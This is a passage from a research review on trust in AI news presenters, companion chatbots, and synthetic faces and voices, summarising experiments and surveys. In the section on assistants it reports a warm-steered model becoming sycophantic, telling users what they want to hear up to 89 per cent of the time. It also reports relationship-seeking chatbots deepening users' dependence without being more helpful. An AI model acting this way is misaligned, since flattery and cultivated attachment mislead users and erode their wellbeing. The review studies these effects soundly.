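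Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. The 1994 participants used computers mainly for email and word processing, and had rarely used one that gave praise. In another study Heyselaar mentions, people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likeable, believable and intimate with each conversation. But the replication compares only two points in time, so it can't distinguish fading novelty from a chance result in the original study's very small sample.

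Heyselaar acknowledges another possible explanation. People now expect computers to be connected, so participants may have been polite to both because they thought the first computer would receive what they typed into the second. The two averages of 5.7 would fit this explanation because they are close to the polite score from 1994, although scores from different students thirty years apart may not be comparable.

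Leichtmann and Nitsch also found no politeness towards robots in 2020, in the only attempt listed in the replication record for the 1999 study. *One size fits all?* used a task that measures small acts of consideration, and found that people did not show robots the consideration they show humans, even after the researchers adapted the setting and materials to suit robots.

These results don't show that people ignore a human face or voice, because the 1994 experiment deliberately avoided both. Its computer also called itself "this computer" instead of "I". Results with more human-like systems are less discouraging for the theory. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* partly replicated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style still increased social presence, the sense of being with somebody, but the effects were generally smaller than in the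 original.

A revised version of the theory fits both sets of results. As *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* explains it, people who spend a lot of time with media technology gradually develop habits for dealing with it that are separate from those they use with people. A user might thank an assistant at the end of a conversation but interrupt it in a way that would be rude to a colleague. On this view, experiments with human newsreaders are only a rough guide to how audiences respond to synthetic ones, and they become less useful as audiences gain experience.

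### When looking human helps and when it hurts

If people treat computers socially, more human-like cues should bring more warmth and probably more trust. Two other ideas predict that looking human can backfire.

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication scholar at Penn State, proposed the machine heuristic in 2008, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people because they have no opinions or interests. Cues trigger it, so anything that reminds the audience that a machine is involved should make the content seem more neutral, and a convincing human face should weaken the effect. The rule is often wrong, since a generated anchor reads whatever script somebody gives it, so Xinhua's anchors are no more neutral than the state news agency that runs them.

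The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described the uncanny valley in 1970. He suggested that people like robots more as robots become more human-like, until the likeness is almost complete and small flaws become disturbing. Affection then drops sharply, and recovers only when the likeness is good enough for the flaws to disappear.

The predictions differ among the presenters discussed earlier. Ananova, who was obviously artificial, should benefit most from the machine heuristic and cause little unease. An anchor with a stiff head and lips that don't quite match the words should fall into the uncanny valley. Channel 4's Aisha Gaban should have avoided the uncanny valley but gained nothing from the machine heuristic until the closing revelation that she was artificial.

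Mori's idea is about affection and Sundar's is about perceived accuracy, so both could be true of the same presenter. For example, a viewer might find an anchor creepy and still believe the news.

*@VirtualInfluencer*, a student project by Nguyen and Checchio that Sundar supervised, compared reactions to more and less human-like virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters who post on social media. People found the more human-like characters more credible in video, but human likeness made no difference to credibility in still images. Perceived realism explained the effect of video on credibility, while perceived eeriness did not. The project used only female characters and found no sign of an uncanny valley at the level of realism it tested.

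In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) tested two AI presenters that gave the same sleep advice to 536 people in China. One was a stylised 3D figure that stood almost still. The other looked almost photographic, gestured, greeted the viewer and used more personal language. Both videos carried a permanent notice that AI had generated them.

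The realistic presenter gave viewers a stronger sense of social presence, even with the notice on screen. Viewers who felt more social presence also rated the presenter as more credible, and those who found the presenter more credible trusted the advice more. After accounting for any effect through presence and credibility, Huo and colleagues found no significant effect of the presenter's design on trust in the advice. The design may still have affected trust through those impressions, but viewers reported presence, credibility and trust at the same time, so the data can't show that presence led to trust. Rosaen and colleagues similarly created the social feeling but could not show that it caused people to accept the message.

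### Weeks and months with an assistant

People should bond more easily with an assistant that answers back than with a recorded presenter. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

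Fang and colleagues found that people who used either of the chatbot's human-like voices were slightly less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent with it. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. Typed conversations also contained more emotion and personal disclosure, perhaps because people can type in private or imagine whatever voice they like.

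However, the adjustment for time complicates the comparison. People chose to spend about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 minutes with text, and those who spent more time were more dependent. If the voice caused the longer use, the adjustment may hide part of its effect. Becoming dependent may also have led people to use the chatbot more. Average dependence started low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

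Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied an assistant's warmth more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. With it they made five versions of one model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

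On scales from 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions raised users' sadness about the end of the week's conversations by 6 points compared with the cold versions, and their feeling that the AI understood them by 10. They also moved users' view of the AI 14 points away from a tool and towards a friend, although the average user still placed it nearer to a tool.

The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in liking, however, shrank over time. People found them 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Feelings of being understood also declined over the month, while sadness at parting increased, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that, for every 23 users, a relationship-seeking model produces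 one more such person than a cold model would.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, though Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned them to the two lengths of contact. Warmth affected goodbyes less than it affected people's reported feelings. Users of the relationship-seeking versions, taken together, were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, because many users of the coldest version also did.

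Most measures of attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest level. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, with excessive emotion in place of a flawed face, though this is only an analogy because participants saw no face. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

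Longer studies follow people who chose an AI companion for themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers adjusted for the many who dropped out, but unhappy people may also be more likely to keep using a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that active users of Replika, another companion service, rated their companion as closer than a close friend. Among the losses they considered, only losing a pet would cause them more grief. These are committed users, so their answers don't show how strong such bonds usually are.

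### Attachment without belief, and belief without attachment

Studies of attachment can't replace studies of factual trust, because people can feel either one without the other. Someone can miss an assistant and still check its arithmetic, and drivers follow satellite navigation into unfamiliar towns without feeling any affection for it.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which analyses conversations with AI companions, puts "parasocial trust" and emotional dependence in separate categories. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else, which is a sign of dependence. Another had discussed a romantic interest several times with a chatbot called Psychologist and returned for more guidance. He was trusting its judgement on a subject where neither could easily check the advice.

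Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of research on chatbot users, says that baseline trust predicted later dependence in this study. But Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end of the four weeks, so dependence may have increased trust, or the chatbot's usefulness may have increased both. Trust was also not one of the team's preregistered main outcomes, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists as loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

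Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than freely chosen ones. People can apparently come to need an assistant because it explains things and gives advice, even with little intimacy.

Kirk and colleagues come closer to separating attachment from reliance. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI clearly increased attachment, but people rated them no more helpful than the cold versions. Reliance rose by only 2.7 points. The reliance measure covered both wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice, so even this small increase may partly reflect a wish for company.

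The topic of conversation made a larger difference. People who discussed their own emotions and personal lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed government policy, although they rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. Reliance can therefore be higher where people see less benefit. The comparison does not prove that intimacy made people less critical, because personal problems give them more advice to act on.

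An assistant can also persuade people who have no bond with it and good reason to doubt it. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that had repeatedly argued for wrong answers still persuaded 61 per cent of the participants who disagreed with it on the last question.

Neither of the four-week trials reports whether attached users became worse at telling an assistant's true claims from its false ones. But when Kirk and colleagues tested the model itself, its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 37 to 89 per cent as they steered it from its coldest setting to its warmest. These settings were more extreme than any in the four-week trial, but the rate climbed steadily between them. People who get no feedback tend to trust advisers who agree with them, so a warmer assistant could gain trust while becoming less reliable.

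## Are AI news presenters believed as much as human ones?

A viewer may feel personally addressed by a presenter and still doubt the news. To test belief directly, researchers can show two audiences the same report, with a human presenter for one and a synthetic presenter for the other, and compare how much they trust it. Few such experiments have used video. The most direct one found no clear difference in trust, but surveys find strong public resistance to news made by AI.

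### The same news from a person and from a machine

*Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors* (Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro, 2025) describes an online experiment that randomly assigned 152 people to watch a video with an AI-generated anchor and 154 to watch the same video with a human presenter. The two groups reported similar levels of trust.

However, the groups differed in more than the presenter. Only viewers of the AI anchor were told about personalised news technology. This might have raised trust among people who liked the idea of tailored news and lowered it among people worried about data collection. The experiment can't separate these reactions from the effect of the presenter. If the description raised trust, it could have hidden a loss of trust caused by the anchor being artificial.

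Finding no difference in trust also doesn't show that trust is equal. With about 150 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages has a margin of error of roughly 0.22 standard deviations. If the AI anchor lowered trust by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would miss the effect more often than detect it. To show that audiences trust two presenters about equally, researchers have to decide beforehand on the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit.

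The anchor may also be dated. Breviglieri's 2022 master's thesis on a closely related question, *The perception of trust in personalized video news generated by artificial intelligence*, is three years older than the article, and synthetic presenters have improved a great deal since.

Both groups watched the same news, so its accuracy did not vary. The experiment measured how much people trusted the presenters, but it cannot show whether either group trusted its presenter too much.

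To test for over-trust, researchers would need to have a human and a synthetic presenter each read both true and false scripts, then compare viewers' discernment (how well they tell true claims from false ones) for each presenter. If each person watches only one clip, detecting a change in discernment takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large change in average belief. Having each viewer judge a dozen claims would reduce the number of people needed.

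### When only the voice is artificial

Listeners clearly preferred the human voice in a small, audio-only Chinese experiment, Gong's *AI voices reduce cognitive activity?* (2023). Thirty adults each heard two different 30-second clips from neutral television news, one read by a person and the other by an AI voice. They rated each clip from 1 to 5 for credibility, which Gong defined as their judgement of whether the content was true.

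Listeners found the human voice more credible by 1.27 standard deviations, a very large difference, and also more fluent, but not significantly easier to understand. Gong suggests that the AI's intonation and its handling of certain syllables may explain the ratings. If so, listeners were reacting to flawed speech software, and a better AI voice might not have been rated lower. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. Although 30 people took part, the statistical test used only ten pairs of scores, and the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 standard deviations.

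Gong then recorded listeners' brain activity with scalp electrodes while one group heard human newsreaders and another heard AI voices. Of four frequency bands, only the beta band, which earlier research links to attention and emotional arousal, differed between the groups, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The study had 30 listeners, but the test used 66 observations, which matches 33 electrodes in each of two groups. If Gong counted electrodes as though they were separate people, the result is much less certain than it looks.

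In a later round, emotional news produced a stronger brain response when a person read it than when an AI voice did, while neutral news produced much the same response with either voice. Gong thinks the stronger response may reflect trust in the human voice. But people can also concentrate hard on a report because they doubt it, so this kind of brain activity is poor evidence of belief.

Gong did not vary accuracy either. The AI voices read scripts from real television news, so if those reports were accurate, listeners who rated the AI voices lower trusted them too little.

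Knowing that a voice is artificial may also affect an audience, whatever the voice sounds like. *Voices of Authority?!* (2026) tested for this effect by playing the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people and giving two groups different information about its origin. Those who knew that AI had made it felt significantly less need to check the facts. They also tended to rate the synthetic hosts as more trustworthy and knowledgeable, as the machine heuristic would predict.

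Wanting to check less is closer to reliance than a credibility rating is, and it could lead to over-reliance if the podcast is inaccurate. Everyone heard the same recording, so the experiment can't show whether the listeners who knew about the AI became worse at spotting errors. The sample was also small, at sixty people, and Gong cites two earlier experiments with the opposite result, in which listeners found news less credible when researchers attributed it to a machine newscaster, even though AI voices read it. Gong also mentions a study of weather bulletins that found no difference between AI and human newsreaders in what listeners intended to do. Research on written news is similarly mixed. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies, found mostly either no effect on credibility or effects that depended on the conditions.

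Turvill's *Study: AI news videos benefit from a human touch* describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers obtained three short videos about each of 14 news events. One was highly automated, one was partly automated with help from human editors, and one was made entirely by humans. A hundred people rated each of the 42 videos, and viewers preferred those that journalists had produced or edited. Better editing could explain this preference, even if viewers did not distrust AI. Preferring a video is also different from believing it, and the experiment did not compare accurate reports with inaccurate ones.

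### Lifelike, cartoonish or custom-made

In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag found that German viewers considered realistic avatars more trustworthy than stylised ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. The uncanny valley, the unease people can feel at almost-human figures, also suggests that a stylised presenter might be safer.

The 491 participants each watched one of four one-minute videos in which a realistic or stylised avatar, either male or female, explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The script came from a popular German science communicator and described real findings. The videos carried no AI label. Participants then rated the speaker's expertise, integrity and benevolence (whether the speaker seemed to mean well) on five-point scales.

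The realistic avatars scored higher on all three measures, but the effects were small. After allowing for viewers' characteristics, realism accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in perceived expertise, 3 per cent for integrity and 4 per cent for benevolence. Viewers also rated male avatars as more expert than female ones. The stylised man had the highest average score for expertise, 3.91 out of 5, and the stylised woman the lowest, 3.44. Each type of avatar appeared in only one video, so a quirk of a particular face could have affected these results.

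The experiment does not refute the uncanny valley, because neither type of avatar came close to passing for a person. Viewers rated the "highly realistic" avatars only 2.90 out of 5 for realism and the stylised ones 2.07. An avatar with only a few flaws might have disturbed them.

Many participants also answered "don't know" when asked about the avatar's character, which probably helps explain why the main comparisons include only about 400 of the 491 participants. In earlier interviews, people had found it hard to judge whether an avatar was sincere or fair. This difficulty is reasonable, because an avatar has no intentions of its own and viewers can't see the producer, whose sincerity matters.

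All four avatars read the same accurate script, so the higher ratings for the realistic ones may mean that viewers' trust came closer to the level the script's accuracy justified. A realistic avatar might make a false script more believable by just as much, but Baake and colleagues did not test this.

Chinese viewers preferred cartoon AI anchors to lifelike ones in *What Do You Think of AI?* (Xue, Li and Jin, 2022). Xue and colleagues asked how attractive people found the anchors and whether they would want to watch them, not whether they believed them. They ran two online studies of 200 people each. The lifelike anchors were Xinhua's, and the cartoon ones looked like Japanese animated characters. Each anchor was male or female and had either a natural or a cartoonish voice. All read the same 35-second item about a meeting of young scientists.

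Viewers found the cartoon anchors more attractive than the lifelike ones, female anchors more attractive than male ones, and natural voices more attractive than cartoonish ones. The natural voices were recordings of two professional newsreaders from Shanghai, and the researchers made the cartoonish versions by running those recordings through an audio effect. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how audiences react to synthetic speech, and neither included a human presenter on screen.

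An anchor's attractiveness had more effect on whether people wanted to watch if they had no firm idea of what a newsreader should be like. People who expected someone serious and dignified could find the cartoon anchor appealing and still not want to get the news from it.

Some of the statistics in the first study are hard to believe. It reports that the anchor's appearance, gender and voice accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in attractiveness ratings, which is extremely high for a matter of taste. It also lists three degrees of freedom for a comparison between two types of appearance, which should have one. The study may be right about which anchors participants preferred, but its figures for how strongly they preferred them are unreliable.

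The German and Chinese results are compatible, since people can enjoy looking at a character even if they wouldn't rely on it for information about gene therapy. Familiarity may matter too. Xue and colleagues suggest that the cartoon anchors reminded viewers of virtual pop idols such as Luo Tianyi, who is famous in China.

When undergraduates at Towson University in Maryland designed their own AI news presenters, they mostly wanted one who looked real. Powers describes the sessions, which involved 46 students, in *New research reveals who young adults choose to deliver news*, published by the Reynolds Journalism Institute in Missouri. Each student typed a description of an ideal presenter into an AI video tool, chose a voice by listening to samples reading a short news script, and explained the choices aloud. All of them had made a presenter within 20 minutes, though few had seen an AI presenter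 before.

Many participants based their presenter on someone familiar. One student recreated her mother and gave her a soothing voice, and others chose Bruce Lee, a local weatherman or Walter Cronkite, the American anchorman of the 1960s and 1970s. Conventional newsreaders were also common, often middle-aged white men in suits, even though 59 per cent of the participants were students of colour. Others wanted a presenter who looked like them, and some said they would take news from such a person more seriously. Most disliked robotic voices and odd-looking eyes or fingers. One student said, "If someone looks more natural, I trust them more."

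The study involved 46 students from one university and had no fixed set of presenters to compare, so it can't show how much any of these features raises trust. The reasons the students gave are more useful, although features that a user picks from a menu provide no information about the script. The students weren't asked to tell true stories from false ones, so it remains unknown whether people would be easier to deceive with a presenter they designed themselves.

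### What people say about AI in the news

*Generative AI and News Report 2025*, by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, presents the results of an annual survey on generative AI by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 19 per cent were comfortable with artificial presenters or authors, compared with 55 per cent for AI correcting spelling and grammar and 53 per cent for AI translation. The question covered both presenters and authors, so the 19 per cent figure doesn't measure comfort with presenters alone.

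The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* added Australia, Finland and Norway to the countries surveyed. *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (Coats, 2026) reports that only 12 per cent of people in the nine countries were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, unchanged since 2024. The share rises to 19 per cent if people provide some oversight, according to *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The 2025 figure for artificial presenters was also 19 per cent, but this is a coincidence, as the survey questions were different. People in every country preferred human involvement, and they were especially uncomfortable with the use of AI for commentary and opinion.

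*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) found that 72 per cent of people who already used AI for news trusted its answers. Trust was similar among those who used it for factual questions (75 per cent) and advice (76 per cent).

Another of the institute's surveys, the Digital News Report 2026, produced a less favourable figure. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44 per cent of active users trust AI-generated news. Most of these percentages describe different groups of people or trust in different things, as the table shows.

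| Answer | Who answered | Year | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with news made entirely by humans | Public, six countries | 2025 | 62% | Simon and colleagues |
| Comfortable with news led by humans with some AI help | Public, six countries | 2025 | 43% | Simon and colleagues |
| Comfortable with artificial presenters or authors | Public, six countries | 2025 | 19% | Simon and colleagues |
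| Comfortable with news made entirely by AI | Public, nine countries | 2026 | 12% | Abu-Fadel |
| Trust ChatGPT | Public, six countries | 2025 | 29% | Simon and colleagues |
| Trust AI answers in search results | People who had encountered them | 2025 | 50% | Simon and colleagues |
| Trust AI-generated news | Active users | 2026 | 44% | The Decoder |
| Trust AI's answers about news | People who used AI for news | 2026 | 72% | Simon |

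### Why 12 per cent and 72 per cent can both be right

Much of the gap arises because the two figures describe different groups of people. Only 9 per cent of people in the six countries with earlier data use AI for news, so the 72 per cent of them who trust it make up between 6 and 7 per cent of the public. All of these people could be among the 12 per cent who are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, so the two findings need not conflict.

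Such self-selection is likely, because people who expect good answers are more likely to try AI for news, and those who are disappointed can stop. Trust is also lower among people who had less choice. In 2025, half of those who encountered AI answers in search results trusted them, and many had never asked for them. Among the public as a whole, including people who had never used it, 29 per cent trusted ChatGPT. The questions and years differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

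Self-selection can't explain everything, though. About 20 per cent of people use AI for advice, and if 76 per cent of them trust it, those who do make up 15 per cent of the public. Only 12 per cent are comfortable with AI-made news, so some people apparently trust an assistant's advice but don't want AI to produce their news. The difference is only three points, and the two figures cover slightly different sets of countries. But the true number of such people is probably larger, because the two groups are unlikely to overlap perfectly.

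These people may be consistent, because comfort and trust are different things. "News made entirely by AI" means news without journalists, whereas an assistant's answer about the news often draws on articles that journalists wrote. Someone can reasonably want reporters to gather the facts and a machine to summarise them. Discomfort may also come from concern about journalists' jobs, or about who would be responsible for mistakes.

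Doubts about accuracy still affect how much people trust AI news. In 2025, people who expected AI to make news less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 19 percentage points. Only 33 per cent thought that journalists always or often checked AI's output before publishing it. Human checks failed to catch Mirage's misnaming of a shepherd, which suggests that these worries have some basis.

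Both questions were about trust, but their different wording probably affected the responses. "AI-generated news" may make people think of articles or broadcasts made by machines, while "the answers" refers to something the user asked for and found useful. This could explain some of the difference between 44 and 72 per cent, although the two surveys also had different samples.

Convenience explains people's use of AI better than their trust in it. Simon reports that 64 per cent gave faster or easier answers as a reason for using AI, and 56 per cent mentioned being able to use ordinary language. Only 21 per cent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. This is compatible with high trust, because a user can consider an answer good enough without thinking it better than a newspaper's.

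Convenience helps to explain why more people use AI for news even though attitudes to AI journalism haven't changed. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people using AI for news tripled from 3 to 9 per cent, while the share comfortable with news made entirely by AI stayed at 12 per cent. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) also finds that only a minority of people use chatbots for news.

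The same convenience may discourage checking. The Decoder reports that only 4 per cent of active users regularly click through to the original sources. In 2025, a third of people who saw AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, but that figure is self-reported and concerns a different kind of tool. Users who don't look at the source lose one of their few chances to find out that an answer was wrong.

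High trust among users does not prove over-trust. The 72 per cent is a share of people rather than of claims, and nobody checked the answers those people had received. If the assistants were nearly always right, the sceptical 28 per cent might be wrong to doubt them.

The surveys also don't show how people would react to an actual synthetic presenter. Many respondents have probably never knowingly watched one, so they were judging an idea, and a question about AI prompts them to compare it with a human journalist. Viewers in an experiment such as Breviglieri's see and rate only one presenter. Someone scrolling through TikTok also sees one presenter at a time, and the video may not indicate that the presenter is artificial. A person who sincerely tells YouGov that they dislike the idea of AI newsreaders could therefore still believe one when they watch it.

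## Can people recognise artificial faces and voices, and which do they trust more?

Viewers will judge an unlabelled synthetic presenter as a person unless something gives it away. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that what they see and hear is authentic until they have a reason to doubt it. Most research on whether people notice artificial faces and voices has used still photographs and short recordings, and less has used talking video.

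### Faces that pass for photographs

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published the best-known study of synthetic faces. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, in which one program makes images while another tries to tell them from real photographs. Scientific American reports that 315 people sorted real faces from synthetic ones with 48.2 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Another 219 people learned beforehand what to look for and reached 59 per cent, according to The Decoder. A further 223 rated how trustworthy the faces looked, and on average rated the synthetic ones 7.7 per cent higher.

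*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) concludes that viewers can't rely on unease to warn them that a face is artificial. The uncanny valley hypothesis would predict the opposite, because it holds that almost human faces unsettle people.

In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data by the race of the faces. People had judged White synthetic faces to be human 69.5 per cent of the time, but photographs of White people only 52.2 per cent. For all other faces the figures were almost equal, at 50.5 and 51.3 per cent. Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 White Americans and found the same pattern, at 65.9 per cent for synthetic faces and 51.1 per cent for real ones. Four of the five faces that people most often took for human were synthetic.

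Miller and colleagues call this effect "hyperrealism". Participants could see a difference between the two sets of faces but misread it. Their d′ was −0.49, and it would have been zero if they could not tell the sets apart.

### Why an average face might seem more real

Psychologists often picture faces as points in a space with the average face at the centre. Most real faces lie fairly near the centre, and distinctive ones lie further out. A program that learns from thousands of photographs tends to reproduce their most common features, so the faces it generates should cluster near the centre, where faces look familiar and well proportioned.

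To test this account, Miller and colleagues asked 610 people, who didn't know that any of the faces were synthetic, to rate them on 14 qualities such as symmetry and attractiveness. The raters found the synthetic faces more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. The people who had tried to sort the faces wrongly took familiarity and good proportions as signs of a real person, but they were right to suspect more attractive faces. A machine-learning program sorted the faces with 94 per cent accuracy from the 14 ratings alone, so people had perceived enough to tell the faces apart but had used that information badly.

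If this account is right, the effect should depend on the program's training pictures. About 69 per cent of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, which could explain why only its White faces seemed more real than photographs. A program trained on a different mixture of faces might not produce the effect. Miller and colleagues did not train one, but they suggest comparing programs trained on different mixtures.

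Later measurements weaken the case for averageness. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, mapped 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and calculated how far each face was from the average for its race and gender. Synthetic faces were closer to the average than real ones, but the most average synthetic faces were no more likely to pass as real than the others. When they divided the faces into 24 groups by source, race and gender, more average faces looked more trustworthy in ten groups and less trustworthy in one, with no significant trend in the other thirteen.

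These measurements cover only the shape of a face, so they would not detect skin that a program has made unnaturally smooth. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people with exceptional face-recognition skills were slightly better than others at spotting synthetic faces, apparently because they noticed the faces' "hyper-average" look.

### Newer faces look less real but more trustworthy

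Many newer image generators use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes experiments by Alexis McGuire and colleagues that compared diffusion faces with real ones and with faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator. The 169 people who sorted the faces were right 58.4 per cent of the time, and found the diffusion faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 ones. Yet other people, rating trustworthiness from 1 to 7, gave diffusion faces an average of 4.70, StyleGAN2 faces 4.36 and real faces 4.03.

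McGuire suggests that people may judge realism and trustworthiness through separate psychological mechanisms. The choice of pictures could also have contributed. The real photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, whereas Adobe trained Firefly, which made the diffusion faces, partly on Adobe's stock photographs. Photographers take stock pictures to appeal to buyers, so this training may have led Firefly to produce pleasant-looking people. The StyleGAN2 faces' advantage of 8 per cent closely matches the 2022 result, but McGuire and colleagues reused the 2022 pictures, so the match is weak evidence about other synthetic faces.

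A later experiment did not find hyperrealism. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults real faces and faces generated by diffusion models for 2.75 seconds each, after a short practice with labelled examples. Participants classified 65.5 per cent of the faces correctly. They judged 74 per cent of the real faces to be real, but only 43 per cent of the synthetic ones. The change of generator may explain this, but Ivory and colleagues also used faces of several races and a much more diverse group of participants than Miller and colleagues had.

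Good looks seem to add only a little to trust. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) paired candidates' profiles with either real faces or AI-generated ones chosen for their attractiveness. In an earlier test, the chosen faces scored 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, while real faces averaged 2.99. Participants rated candidates with AI-generated faces as only slightly more trustworthy, and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Seeing the AI-generated faces also made participants rate the same real candidates as less trustworthy.

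Knowing what a presenter looks like may not help viewers spot an AI-generated copy. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that people could not tell whether a picture of a familiar face was real or AI-generated.

### Cloned voices

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans using ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In January 2024, someone used the same service to make a fake phone message in which President Biden appeared to tell Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary.

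Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely confused two real speakers with similar voices, so they weren't saying yes to everything. The researchers had not told them that any of the voices might be artificial, and people listening to a cloned newsreader would be in much the same position.

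Another 300 people, who knew that some voices were artificial, judged one clip at a time. They identified 60.8 per cent of the clones as artificial and 67.4 per cent of the real voices as real. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Newsreaders mostly read from scripts, so their voices may be among the harder ones to judge.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared voice clones with generic AI voices, which software generates without copying a particular person. The table shows how often people judged synthetic and real examples to be real in this and the other experiments.

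| What people judged | Synthetic taken for real | Real taken for real | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White StyleGAN2 faces | 66% | 51% | Miller and colleagues |
| Diffusion faces | 43% | 74% | Ivory and colleagues |
| Generic AI voices | 39% | 72% | Lavan and colleagues |
| Voice clones | 70% | 72% | Lavan and colleagues |
| Voice clones | 39% | 67% | Barrington and colleagues |
| Voice clones | 49% | 56% | Ivory and colleagues |

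Ivory and colleagues used the same recordings as Lavan and colleagues, yet the share of clones that passed as real fell from 70 to 49 per cent. Their listeners were barely better at telling clones from people (d′ of 0.20, compared with 0.13). They were mainly more suspicious, so they also rejected more of the real voices. One possible reason is that Lavan and colleagues included the generic voices, which made everything else sound more human. In two earlier experiments by the same team, listeners judged identical human recordings to be human 81 per cent of the time among generic voices but only 62 per cent among clones, so good clones can make people doubt real speakers.

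Lavan and colleagues also had listeners rate the voices from 0 to 100 before telling them that some were artificial. Generic AI voices scored 57.9 for trustworthiness and human voices 53.8. Clones scored about two points higher than human voices, but the difference was not significant. Listeners also rated the generic voices as much more dominant than the human ones, at 58.1 compared with 40.4.

Gong's listeners, by contrast, found human newsreaders more credible than AI voices. Researchers have often attributed such results to unnatural-sounding speech, but listeners in Lavan's experiment rated generic AI voices as more trustworthy than human ones, even though the AI voices sounded less real.

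Listeners have few dependable clues for recognising artificial voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but did not help them identify it. Ivory and colleagues found that people who said they had paid attention to breathing did slightly better. That result may be due to chance, and it is puzzling because Lavan and colleagues had edited the breaths out of the recordings.

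### Talking video, with and without a warning

Video gives viewers more to examine, such as lip timing. Barrington and colleagues note that some studies found people only slightly better than chance at judging videos of people talking, while a large study of fabricated political speeches found accuracy of 80 per cent or more. Many viewers know how famous politicians talk but have no such knowledge of an invented presenter.

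People may not notice a fake if nobody has told them to look for one. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed 1,093 people in Britain five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine videos, and 34.1 per cent reported something odd. In a second group, where one of the five videos was a high-quality deepfake, 32.9 per cent reported something odd. People who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something odd, even when every video was genuine.

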